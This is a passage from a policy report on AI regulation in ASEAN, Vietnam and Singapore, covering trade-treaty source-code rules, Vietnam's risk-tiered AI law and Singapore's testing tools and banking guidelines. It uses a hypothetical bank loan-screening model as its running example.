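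This evidence is indirect because the official summaries list the agreement's subjects but omit the operative wording of its AI article. JETRO's forecast is probably right, but confirming it requires the article's exact wording. A single "shall" followed by a specific action would disprove it.

### Source code and access to models

Abu Hassan reports that Singapore's trade ministry named source-code protection as another new area in DEFA. Source code is the text programmers write to create software. Companies fear that a government that demands their source code might pass it to local competitors, so many recent trade agreements forbid governments from requiring it as a condition of selling software in their country.

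The same ban can get in the way of a regulator with good reasons to look. Suppose Thailand's banking supervisor suspects that the loan-screening model treats applications in Thai unfairly. It could investigate at three depths:

- Outputs: it runs 500 past applications through the bank's own account and counts the errors.
- Records: it asks for logs, earlier test results and the developer's documentation.
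- The system itself: it examines the code, the training data or the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine the model's answers.

A ban on requiring developers to disclose source code would still let the supervisor test outputs and, in most cases, read records. These would be enough to establish that Thai applicants face more errors. But the supervisor might need the code to find the cause, or to check that the developer had not built in special behaviour for tests. It is debatable whether such a ban also protects the model's weights, since nobody writes them as text.

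Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam are already bound by a ban of this type as members of the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and Britain. That ban covers only mass-market software, excludes software for critical infrastructure, and protects only owners from another member country. If DEFA follows the same pattern, a software company from Singapore could invoke the ban in Indonesia, but the Californian developer could not, unless it owned the model through a subsidiary in an ASEAN country. DEFA might therefore protect the region's own small AI firms from inspection but not the largest foreign models.

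How much a ban matters for safety depends on its exceptions. JETRO expected DEFA to have a national security exception that governments could use without facing a dispute. This would help an authority that suspected a model was leaking military secrets, but it is poorly suited to cases of unfair lending, which hardly threaten national security. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has a more useful exception, which lets a regulator demand source code for a specific investigation, inspection or court case if it keeps the code confidential. A similar clause in DEFA would cover the Thai supervisor's case. Without one, the supervisor would have to rely on any general exceptions in the treaty, such as one for consumer protection.

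JETRO also wrote that the protection "mirrors" the language of RCEP, the trade agreement between ASEAN members and five Asia-Pacific partners. That comparison is doubtful, because RCEP contains no ban and only lists source code among topics for governments to discuss. JETRO advised Japanese companies to treat DEFA's provisions as political commitments instead of legal guarantees. If that advice is sound, the ban will protect developers and constrain regulators less than its wording suggests.

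### Who could complain

Only governments can bring disputes under ASEAN's economic agreements, so neither a Vietnamese borrower whom the model wrongly rejected nor a consumer group could bring a case under DEFA. Vietnam's government could, in principle, complain that Thailand had breached the treaty, but only if the treaty contained a clause imposing a definite duty.

It is unclear from the official summaries whether DEFA's dispute procedure covers AI. RCEP set a precedent for leaving such subjects out by excluding its whole chapter on electronic commerce from dispute settlement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN’s New Digital Architecture Means for Canada*, written before the signing, predicted that DEFA would rely more on training, gradual implementation and coordination between regulators than on formal disputes.

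Even if dispute settlement covered the whole treaty, it could do more to restrain regulators than to make them act, because the most likely complaints would come from governments acting for their exporters. A company can document a demand for source code and report it to its trade ministry. But a failure to cooperate on AI safety harms nobody in particular, so governments have little reason to spend money and goodwill on a case about it.

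### Useful work without powers over companies

ASEAN could still improve safety by making national regulators more effective, and there is political interest in doing so. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reported in September that Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, saw room for countries with different approaches to regulation to agree on evaluation and incident reporting. Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027, which gives it some influence over the agenda.

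Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident would be an easy first step, and ASEAN already proposed working on one in its 2025 guide. If Vietnam counted every wrongly rejected loan as an incident and Indonesia counted only data leaks, the same fault in a bank's model might produce 60 reports in Vietnam and none in Indonesia. Officials comparing the figures would then wrongly conclude that the problem existed only in Vietnam.

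ASEAN already has an example of how to share such reports. Since May 2025, all its members and its Secretariat have shared information on cyberattacks through a common platform, as part of a regional computer emergency response team. Malaysia coordinated the task force behind it and will also host the AI network, so it could apply some of that experience there. A platform for AI incidents would still depend on national rules or voluntary reporting for its information.

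Training could help most where a supervisor already has legal powers but lacks the skills to use them on AI. For example, learning which records reveal a biased model helps a bank examiner who can demand any record from a lender much more than it helps an official with no such power. Brookings' *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way* (2025) similarly describes an approach that combines local regulation with regional coordination, including on training, research and the management of catastrophic risks.

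The order of the work also matters. *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks* (2025), from the Kuala Lumpur think tank ISIS Malaysia, proposed starting with definitions, guidelines and risk assessment, then moving to training and pilot projects, and consolidating a permanent network only in the last phase. ASEAN instead began with a declaration and a choice of host city.

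Shared tests may be the most promising task, because they could put pressure on developers without requiring legal power. The working group could commission a set of invented loan applications in each of the region's main languages, run the leading models on them and publish the error rates. It would be rating products rather than governments, which fits ASEAN's habit of not singling out its members. A bank choosing between two suppliers could see which model made fewer mistakes in Thai, and the supplier with the worse score would have a commercial reason to improve its model.

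## Vietnam's binding AI law

Unlike ASEAN's working group, Vietnam's authorities can order a company to stop using an AI system. They gained this power on 1 March 2026, when Law No. 134/2025/QH15 took effect. The National Assembly adopted the law on 10 December 2025, with 429 of 434 deputies voting for it, according to Viet Nam News' *Vietnam’s National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025).

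Vietnam wrote the law quickly. In mid-2025 it passed a looser AI framework as part of a law on the digital technology industry. Within three months the government was rushing through a draft to replace that framework, according to Le and Do, who work at a law firm in Vietnam. The adopted text takes many of its concepts from the EU's AI Act and leaves much of the detail to the government. Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, explains how companies should classify AI systems, label their output and report incidents. Decision 33, in force since 15 August, lists the 46 systems that count as high-risk.

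### Who the law covers and what it bans

The law applies to Vietnamese and foreign organisations and individuals involved in AI activities in Vietnam. It exempts AI used solely for defence, security or cryptography. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government's English translation, defines a provider as whoever markets an AI system or puts it into use under its own name, even if another company built it. Developers and deployers have separate duties, and one company can have several of these roles.

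The law bans some uses of AI whatever their level of risk. Nobody may use AI to break other laws, to exploit children, old people or other vulnerable groups, or to cause serious harm by systematically deceiving people with simulated persons or events. The law also forbids false content that could seriously harm national security, public order or social safety, a ban broad enough to cover political speech as well as fraud.

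The law also bans obstructing, disabling or falsifying human oversight. If loan officers at the bank that screens applications with a language model tick "reviewed" on files they have not opened, the bank might be falsifying oversight. Under the ASEAN guides, it would only be ignoring advice about automation bias.

### Three tiers of risk

Providers classify their own systems before putting them into use. The tier then determines what they must do and how closely the authorities check them:

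| Tier | Which systems | Main duties | Official checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Those on the Prime Minister's list | Notify the ministry, assess conformity, manage risks, keep records | Periodic inspections, and others on signs of a violation |
| Medium risk | Unlisted systems that could mislead people who do not realise AI is involved | Notify the ministry, be open about the use of AI | Reports, random checks or independent assessments |
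| Low risk | All others | Answer official questions if there are signs of a violation or harm | Mainly after incidents or complaints |

For the two higher tiers, the provider prepares a file on the system's purpose, users, main data and risk controls, and notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), the portal issues an identification code automatically, so a provider can register a system before any official has read the details. If officials later find a false or inconsistent declaration, they can require a new classification.

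The law describes high-risk systems broadly, as those that could significantly harm people's life, health, rights or interests. According to the law firm VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026), the decree narrows this to the systems on the Prime Minister's list. Companies gain certainty about which systems are covered, but a dangerous system missing from the list escapes the strictest duties until the Prime Minister adds it.

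Of the 46 AI systems that Vietnam lists as high-risk, 31 are in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two in health care, two in banking and one in litigation, according to MLex's *Vietnam releases official list of high-risk AI systems* (2026). *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (Thuy Dung, 2026) reports that the education entries include systems that automatically test and rank learners. Employment is not among the six sectors, so a model that ranks job applicants would probably stay in a lower risk tier.

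### Which tier the loan-screening model belongs to

The list includes automated credit decisions, according to Southeast Asia Connect, a small business news site. If the bank let its model refuse applicants without a loan officer, the system would almost certainly be high-risk. But in the example the model recommends and an officer decides, so the system's risk tier depends on whether the entry's exact wording covers recommendations.

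American business groups have argued that AI that only supports a human decision should generally not count as high-risk. Their argument is reasonable where officers reconsider each case. But if officers at the Hanoi branch followed 995 of every 1,000 recommendations, applicants would be in almost the same position as if the model had decided alone. Exempting the system would then remove protection from the people the list was meant to help.

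If the entry does not cover recommendations, the bank could probably classify the system as low-risk, since Decree 142 can leave internal tools and some back-end processing outside the higher tiers. If the model wrote to applicants to request missing documents, it could become medium-risk, because they might think they were corresponding with a person. The same model could belong to any of the three tiers, depending on how the bank used it. A cautious bank would treat it as high-risk, and the rest of the example assumes that it does.

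### The bank's duties and the supplier's

Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, so it matters whether the provider is a bank that uses a model or the Californian company that sells access to it. According to the legal information site index.vn, Decree 142 classifies AI systems, and it classifies a model only as a component of a particular system. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model may therefore have little to classify until a customer builds something with it.

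| | The bank builds its own screening system on a general-purpose model | The supplier sells a finished screening product under its own brand |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Provider and deployer: classifies, notifies, assesses conformity, keeps records, monitors use | Deployer: monitors use, keeps human intervention possible, reports incidents |
| Californian company | Developer: fixes faults after serious incidents, notifies the authority, supplies information to inspectors | Provider: classifies, notifies, assesses conformity, keeps records, names a contact in Vietnam |

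The bank in the example bought access to a model and uses it for its own loans, which fits the first arrangement better. It would have to document a model it did not build, while the company that knows the model best would have fewer duties. Decree 142 reduces this burden by requiring providers to supply only information within their lawful access and control. But the bank could then leave the question about Vietnamese training data unanswered, much as it could write "unknown" in ASEAN's Annex A.

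A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system requires outside certification, the provider also needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. These rules make foreign companies easier to reach, but a contact point may do no more than receive correspondence. Tilleke & Gibbins say that Decree 142 does not clarify how the rule on representatives applies to services sold across borders.

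The law also provides for a separate list of important applications that must run on national AI infrastructure. If the Prime Minister put loan screening on that list, the bank could no longer send borrowers' applications to a model on servers in California.

### Conformity assessment

Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must establish that it meets the law's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and transparency. VCI Legal describes the process in roughly these steps:

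1. The provider classifies the system and prepares its technical documents.
2. The provider assesses the system itself or hires an assessment body. For some listed systems, an outside body must certify it.
3. The provider publishes the results on the portal.
4. The system goes into use under continuous monitoring, and the provider repeats the assessment after a significant change or an incident.

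According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors*, Decision 33 specifies how each listed system is to be assessed. For a bank, self-assessment would be quicker and cheaper, but the team that chose the model might also approve it. An outside assessor would be more independent, but would need a good way to test the model.

The law requires data to be of good quality "within technical capacity" and to suit the system's purpose, but it does not set a maximum error rate or require results for each language. An assessor could, and should, read the data requirement as calling for a test on loan applications written in Vietnamese, since nearly all of the Hanoi branch's customers would apply in that language. Another assessor might accept a document describing how the supplier filtered its training data. Technical standards could resolve this by specifying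 a test and a pass mark.

### Labels and incident reports

Providers must design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with one. They must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated sound, images and video. Deployers must disclose when content that could mislead the public about real people or events was made with AI, and visibly label imitations of a real person's face or voice. VCI Legal notes that the labelling duties in Decree 142 applied with no grace period.

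These rules would do little for a loan applicant. The marking rule does not cover text, such as the summaries the bank's model writes for staff. Because the system is high-risk, the bank must give affected people general information about how it works and what its risks are. The AI law does not entitle a refused applicant to an explanation of her own case or to a second review by a person, though ASEAN recommends both.

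The rules on incident reporting are more exact. A serious incident is one that causes, or risks causing, significant harm to interests such as life, health, property or human rights. Providers and deployers must send a preliminary report within 72 hours if the incident is urgent, or within five working days otherwise, and a follow-up within 15 days. They must also preserve the relevant logs. Earlier drafts proposed tighter deadlines, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026).

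Suppose the bank discovers on a Monday that its model has misread the income on 60 applications. If it judged that 60 wrongly refused loans amounted to significant harm, it would report the error through the portal, probably by the following Monday. It could instead argue that each refusal was minor and reversible, and report nothing.

The 72-hour deadline runs from discovery, so it puts no pressure on a bank that never looks for mistakes. Deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them, but a bank that monitored only crashes and response times could miss all 60 errors. Comparing 200 randomly chosen summaries with the original applications every month would be a better check, although the law does not specifically require this.

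### What the authorities could do after a breach

Suppose the bank launched its system in October 2026 without a conformity assessment, and an applicant it rejected complained. Inspectors could demand technical files, system logs, training data and other information they needed to find the cause. The law's ordinary reporting duties do not cover source code, detailed algorithms or a model's parameters. But the law requires officials to keep secret any source code they receive, which suggests they may sometimes obtain it.

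The bank could hand over its logs, but the training data would be in California. If the supplier refused to cooperate, the authorities' best leverage might be over the bank. The authorities can temporarily suspend a system if they find its classification false or inconsistent, and can require suspension, recall or reassessment after a serious incident. The bank would then have a strong reason to press its supplier or switch to another supplier, because it could lose its loan system.

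The applicant could also seek compensation. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must pay, unless the victim intentionally caused all the damage or an event such as a natural disaster caused it. The deployer may then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer, subject to their contract. This partly fills the gap in redress that Fong found in ASEAN's 2024 guide. However, the bank would bear most of the cost if it had accepted terms limiting the supplier's liability. The applicant would still have to prove what loss the refusal caused her.

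Fines are the least settled part of the regime. Under the law, violators may face administrative penalties or prosecution, but it sets no amounts and leaves administrative penalties to the government. Baker McKenzie, commenting on the draft, wrote that fines would need a separate sanctions decree to be enforceable. As of early December 2026, no decree was known to set fines for breaching the AI law's own duties, such as classification, notification and conformity assessment.

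A related measure, Decree 401, covers the digital technology industry. It sets maximum fines of 100 million dong for individuals and 200 million dong (less than $8,000) for organisations, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026), on the government's news site. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) and the newspaper Báo Văn Hóa give the decree's starting date as 22 December 2026, but Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Amendes jusqu’à 200 millions de dôngs dans le secteur des technologies numériques* (2026) gives 22 November.

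The offences that Le Courrier du Vietnam describes include fraud in applications for state support and failures to supply data to an industry database. Someone who uses digital products to commit prohibited acts faces a fine of 140 to 170 million dong, unless a specialised law covers the case. This might cover some misuse of AI, but it is a poor fit for a bank that only skipped an assessment. Even the maximum fine would be small for a regional bank. If the government set a similar ceiling for the AI law, suspension would therefore remain the more serious threat.

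Data protection law may be a more immediate concern for the bank, since loan applications are full of personal data. Decree 330, which sets penalties for personal data and cybersecurity violations, took effect on 19 August 2026 and also applies to companies abroad, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. The bank could face penalties under the decree if applicants' records leaked, but a model can judge applicants unfairly without breaking any data rule.

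### The deadlines

Systems already running when the law took effect on 1 March 2026 have 12 months to comply, or 18 months if they are in health care, education or finance. Decision 33 extended the transition to listed systems that began operating before 15 August. With the dates that China Briefing's *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam* and the law firm Morrison Foerster give, the deadlines for high-risk systems are:

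| Start of operation | Banking, health care and education | Other listed sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 August 2026 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| On or after 15 August 2026 | Before launch | Before launch |

If the bank deployed its model on 14 August 2026, it has more than a year to complete the assessment, but if it deployed the model a day later, it had to complete the assessment first. This creates an incentive to rush deployment, although the authorities can suspend an older system during the transition if they find that it risks serious harm.

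### The dispute over timing and capacity

Two days before the law took effect, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American technology trade group, asked Vietnam for an 18-month moratorium (CCIA, 2026). It was particularly concerned about certification and enforcement. It argued that the government had not finished the implementing rules, that companies had too little time to study their obligations, and that Vietnam still had to build its capacity for conformity assessment. It cited enforcement moratoria of 18 months in the EU and 12 months in South Korea, and warned that uncertainty could keep companies out of Vietnam.

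On 20 May, five American business groups raised the matter again in a letter to the prime minister, reproduced in BSA's *U.S. Business Community Concerns Regarding Decree Guiding the Implementation of the Law* (2026). They objected that new systems had no grace period and asked for one of 18 to 24 months from the law's effective date, with no penalties for first violations in that time. They also wanted companies to be able to rely on international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. The groups represent companies that would bear the costs, and they reminded the Vietnamese government of its trade talks with the United States.

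Their complaint about the order of events is nevertheless well founded. The government issued Decree 142 on 30 April, one day before it took effect. The Prime Minister signed the list of high-risk systems two months later. The law also required providers of new medium-risk systems to submit notifications through an online portal that was unavailable for almost six months. In June, Tilleke & Gibbins reported that the portal had not opened and that the ministry had announced no other formal way to submit notifications.

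The shortage of assessors is another argument for delay. VCI Legal wrote in May that it was unclear which organisations were licensed to assess AI systems, and Tilleke & Gibbins were still waiting in June for guidance on assessment methods. If a listed system needs an outside certificate and no organisation is licensed to issue one, its provider cannot launch it lawfully, however safe it is.

None of this justifies postponing the whole law. The bank can report a serious fault, or tell applicants that they are corresponding with a machine, without a licensed assessor. Older systems in finance already had the 18 months that the CCIA requested. The duties for high-risk systems had little practical effect before August because there was no list of those systems until then. A delay limited to certification, lasting until enough assessors had licences, would have met the industry's best objections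 and kept the other protections in place.

The government made some concessions. It relaxed the incident deadlines in the final decree, and in Decision 33 it gave listed systems launched between March and mid-August time to comply. It did not adopt a general moratorium.

The five groups also wanted the government to drop the numerical limits, such as numbers of users, that several ministries had proposed for the high-risk list. They are right that a system with few users can be dangerous. But a count is much easier for an outsider to check than a system's "degree of influence", one of the criteria they preferred. The number of users also affects how much total harm a given error rate causes.

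### What Vietnam had done by December 2026

Nine months after the law took effect, Vietnam had issued its main decree, its list of high-risk systems and an implementation plan. The ministry opened the portal for providers' notifications and incident reports on 28 August, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026). In October, Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* reported that Vietnamese generative AI systems meeting certain conditions could take part in supervised trials with some legal protection.

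All of these steps prepare for enforcement. It is unclear how many systems companies have registered, how many assessors have licences, and whether the ministry has inspected or suspended any AI system under the law. Few high-risk systems could have been due for a full check by December, because those already in use before mid-August have until March or September 2027.

The law should eventually make its enforcement easier to judge. It requires the authorities to publish inspection conclusions and penalty decisions, with exceptions under other laws, and the portal is meant to list penalties and conformity results. An inspection report showing how many Vietnamese applications a bank's credit model misread would be good evidence about safety. The number of registered systems would be much weaker evidence, since a provider can get an identification code just by filling in a form.

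## Singapore's voluntary frameworks and the laws behind them

Singapore's government publishes voluntary AI frameworks and free testing tools, and relies on older laws and existing regulators when an AI system causes harm. The country has no equivalent of Vietnam's AI law, and most companies can ignore the frameworks without penalty. Banks have less freedom because the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, inspects them and has told them how it expects them to manage AI.

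### The frameworks from 2019 to 2026

Singapore's data protection regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission, published the first Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and a second edition a year later. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and also promotes the digital industry, issued a framework for generative AI in May 2024 and one for AI agents in January 2026.

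| Framework | Main advice to a deployer |
|---|---|
| 2019, AI in general | Assign responsibility within the company, decide how far people should be involved, manage data and models, inform customers |
| 2020, second edition | The same, with more on robustness, reproducible results and people other than customers |
| 2024, generative AI | Settle with the developer who is responsible for what, plan for incidents, use outside testers |
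| 2026, AI agents | Limit what an agent can do and reach, require human approval for important actions, test and monitor it, train its users |

If the bank that screens loan applications already followed ASEAN's 2024 guide, it would find little new in the first two editions, which have the same core components. The generative AI framework covers the same nine subjects as ASEAN's 2025 guide, and much of the framework's advice is for developers and governments. The framework's most useful idea for a deployer comes from cloud computing, where the provider and the customer agree in advance which security tasks each will do. Similarly, the bank and its Californian supplier could agree that the supplier will test the model for general faults and the bank will test it on loan applications.

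The framework for agents covers limits on an agent's tools and accounts, which the ASEAN guides leave out. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, has warned that agents can malfunction and weaken human oversight, according to Digital Watch's event summary *Ensuring Safe AI*. IMDA advises companies to give an agent only the access its task requires, and to set checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially if it is hard to reverse. At the bank, closing an applicant's file could be one such checkpoint.

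### How AI Verify and Project Moonshot work

Singapore also gives companies software for testing their systems. AI Verify, introduced in 2022, was built for conventional models that score or classify. A company runs it on its own computers with its own model and test data. The technical tests examine whether results differ between groups of people, which inputs influence the results most, and whether the model still works when the input changes. Staff also complete a checklist of the company's procedures and cite documents as evidence. The software then combines the results in a report.

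Project Moonshot, released in 2024, tests language models and the applications that companies build with them. It has two main functions:

- Benchmarking: the software sends a fixed set of prompts to the model and scores the responses, for example by comparing them with reference answers.
- Red teaming: testers, with or without automated help, write prompts meant to make the model produce harmful or forbidden output.

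The user again receives a report with scores for each test. Neither tool issues a licence or certifies that a system is safe. The company decides who sees the results, so a bank could run Moonshot, find a serious weakness and tell nobody.

The choice of test matters as much as the choice of tool. The bank would learn almost nothing about how well its model reads payslips from a ready-made benchmark for toxic language. It could instead give Moonshot past applications in each language and use the incomes that loan officers had confirmed as the reference answers. Preparing those answers would probably take longer than running the test.

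### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025 IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began a trial in which outside organisations tested generative AI applications. The Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out the rules. Each application had to use at least one language or multimodal model and be in use or intended for use. The tester could not have built or deployed the application. The tests had to be technical rather than a review of procedures, and had to cover the application as well as the model inside it.

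That last rule suits the bank's problem. If the bank's scanning software dropped a digit from a good borrower's salary, a model that reads Tamil well could still recommend refusing her, and a test of the model alone would miss the mistake.

The pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms from Singapore and eight other places. The deployers' applications included a bank's internal chatbot, an assistant for money-laundering investigations and a tool for summarising medical reports. The participants came from ten industries, and the organisers released the results on 29 May 2025, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*.

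One finding was that tests and safeguards do not transfer easily between settings. The testers of a customer service chatbot checked for invented answers and data leaks, but also for religious, racial, political and royal sensitivities. They concluded that a company cannot simply copy a model's input and output filters from one application to another. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reported that experts were also essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting the results. This makes good testing expensive, and small companies would find it hardest to pay for.

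In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants wanted common standards, so that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result. Several also wanted official accreditation for testing firms, and one complained about the cost and complexity of the technology. Testing firms would profit from some of these changes, but the lack of common standards is a real problem. If one firm reported that a bank's model misread 1% of applications and another reported 4%, the bank would need to know whether both had counted the same kind of mistake.

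IMDA also drafted a Starter Kit of voluntary guidelines for testing applications. In 2025 the kit covered four risks: hallucination (false output that looks plausible), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. If a bank's application misread a borrower's salary, the error might count as a hallucination. But the kit did not list unequal error rates between groups of borrowers as a separate risk, so a bank could run all four kinds of test and still overlook unfair treatment.

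The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). A later cohort had 13 pairs of deployers and testers. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange @ ISE and ATxSummit 2026* describes one pair that tested an AI agent for hiring.

These numbers are good evidence that some companies will let outsiders test their systems, but not that the systems became safer. The pilot's three stated aims were to inform testing standards, prepare a market for assurance and improve testing software, and its organisers did not set a target for reducing errors or harm. The participants also volunteered, so they may already have been more careful than other companies.

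Evidence of greater safety could be, for example, a fall in the share of salaries the bank's model misread, measured before a test and again after the bank acted on the results. Singapore's organisers could collect such figures from future cohorts at little extra cost, though deployers might be reluctant to publish bad ones.

### The laws beneath the guidance

Companies that ignore the frameworks must still obey laws that apply whether or not they use AI:

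| Area of law | Who has duties | What an authority can do | Use to someone wrongly refused a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Most private organisations | Order changes in the handling of data, impose financial penalties | Some, if the bank used inaccurate personal data |
| Online safety and criminal harms | Mainly online services and people who post | Order services to block content or accounts | None, unless the supposed lender was a scammer |
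| Medical devices | Makers, importers and suppliers | Refuse to register a device, order a recall | None |
| Banking | Banks | Inspect, issue binding requirements, restrict or revoke a licence | Indirect, through pressure on the bank |

The Personal Data Protection Act of 2012 covers the widest range of companies. Organisations generally need consent to use personal data, with several exceptions, and must protect the data they hold. If they are likely to use the data to make a decision about someone, they must make a reasonable effort to ensure that it is accurate. A bank might breach that duty if it let a model change a salary of S$6,000 to S$600 without any check. It is less clear whether the act covers a poor judgement based on correct data. The maximum penalty is S$1 million or, for larger companies, 10% of annual turnover in Singapore. For a big bank, that penalty could far exceed the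 fines that Vietnam has set for its digital technology industry.

In March 2024, Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission published advisory guidelines on using personal data in AI systems that make recommendations or decisions. The guidelines explain when companies may use data to develop a system without asking for new consent, and encourage companies to tell people how AI affects decisions about them. The Personal Data Protection Act gives someone who is refused a loan no general right to an explanation or to have a person reconsider the decision.

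The online safety laws deal with a different kind of harm. Under 2022 amendments to the Broadcasting Act, IMDA can order social media services to block the most harmful content for users in Singapore. The Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023 lets the authorities act against content and accounts linked to crimes such as scams. In November 2025 parliament passed another law creating a commission for victims of online abuse, including some victims of deepfakes. If a criminal cloned a loan officer's voice to steal deposits, these laws could help shut down the accounts involved. They are much less suited to correcting the model that cloned the voice, which anyone could still use from another account.

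Sector licensing can require checks before anyone suffers harm. Software that helps diagnose disease can count as a medical device, and companies may not sell most medical devices until the Health Sciences Authority registers them. So Singapore already has a compulsory check for some high-risk AI, although it doesn't use that term. A company selling software that ranks job applicants needs no comparable approval.

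### What MAS found in the banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) began advising financial firms on AI in 2018, when it worked with them on principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. In mid-2024 it reviewed how selected banks managed their AI, and that December it published its observations in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024).

Most of the banks kept a formal inventory recording where they used AI, for what purpose and in which country. They rated each system by its effect on the bank and its customers, its complexity, and how much the bank relied on it. Systems with higher ratings usually faced stricter checks. One bank had an independent unit validate every AI system. Most of the others did this only for the riskier systems and had developers review one another's work on the rest.

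Credit decisions could require the highest standard of explanation, under which developers had to justify every input and staff had to be able to see which inputs influenced a particular result. For systems with a large effect on individuals, most banks also checked whether the model systematically disadvantaged a group. They listed protected characteristics, such as sex, race and age, then searched the training data for these and for other data that could stand in for them.

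Generative AI fits this routine badly. Banks usually bought the models from outside companies, which might refuse to disclose their training data, and there were no established methods for explaining the output or judging its fairness. So most of the banks used generative AI to help staff rather than to deal with customers directly. Some were also exploring extra tests of their own and contracts that would let them audit the supplier.

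MAS is a good source on these practices because it can demand internal documents. But it set out to collect good practices to share, and it did not name the banks or say how many fell short. It described what "most banks" did but not how well they did it. MAS also reported no rates of wrong or unfair decisions, so its review cannot show that customers of the more careful banks fared better.

### The 2026 guidelines

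MAS proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, as Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reported. As of December 2026 the guidelines had not yet taken effect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, they do so in two stages:

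- From 7 October 2027: oversight by boards and senior managers, and systems for managing AI risk.
- From 7 October 2028: controls over the life of each AI system, and the skills and capacity to apply them.

CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that a bank remains accountable for AI that another company develops, operates or provides. So the loan-screening bank could not excuse a bad model by blaming its supplier. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) notes that firms may adapt their controls to their risks. MAS would therefore expect much stronger controls for loan screening than for a tool that sorts office email.

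The financial industry wanted MAS to make that difference clearer. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, objected that the draft's scope was too broad and could require full AI governance for internal tools with little impact. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, the law firm Linklaters thought the draft less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but expected it to require major compliance work. The industry's concern is reasonable, since a bank that spends months documenting harmless tools has less time for its credit model. But a bank cannot know which tools are harmless until it has listed them all, and a short inventory entry takes little time.

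To make the work easier, MAS also released a toolkit in March 2026 with a handbook and case studies, which it developed with 24 financial firms and other partners. The Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook on safeguards for generative AI the same month, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*.

AI agents need further safeguards, which MAS and financial firms were developing by July 2026 (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*). MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful. Banks that deploy agents before then will have to apply the general guidelines to them.

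### How an inspector gives guidance force

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issues legally binding notices and non-binding guidelines. Breaching a guideline is not an offence and does not by itself bring a fine. However, MAS may consider how well a firm follows the guidelines when it assesses the firm's risk, and a poor assessment can lead to closer supervision.

If an inspector found that the bank's AI inventory omitted the loan-screening model, the inspector might expect the bank to correct this by a certain date. If the bank did nothing, MAS could treat the omission as a sign of weak risk management and use its powers under banking law, for instance to issue a binding direction or restrict part of the bank's business. The bank would face these consequences for poor management, since the guidelines carry no penalty of their own.

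MAS has used such powers over other technology. In 2023, after repeated failures of digital services at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, MAS increased the capital that DBS had to hold against operational risk. It later stopped the bank from making non-essential IT changes for six months. These measures were far more serious for a bank than a small fine. But banking app outages are easy to notice, and MAS has binding rules on the reliability of important systems. MAS might act more slowly on a model that wrongly refuses loans to a few dozen applicants a month.

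Banking supervision comes close to making AI safety practice enforceable. MAS has authority over banks, can detect a missing test and can impose serious consequences. But the duty to test is weak because the guidelines let a bank argue that a different or smaller test was proportionate to the risk.

### The loan-screening model under MAS supervision

Suppose MAS inspects the bank's Singapore branch in November 2028, when both stages of the guidelines are in effect. The branch accepts applications in English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. A loan officer makes every decision, but the model affects people's access to credit, so the bank has rated it as a high risk. The inspector might proceed as follows:

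1. Check that the inventory describes the model's actual use, including the languages and the version the supplier now provides.
2. Read the independent validation and ask who chose the test data.
3. Compare error rates between languages and between groups of borrowers.
4. Examine how often loan officers overrule the model, and whether they read the original applications.
5. Read the supplier's contract to see whether the bank can obtain test results and learn of changes to the model in advance.

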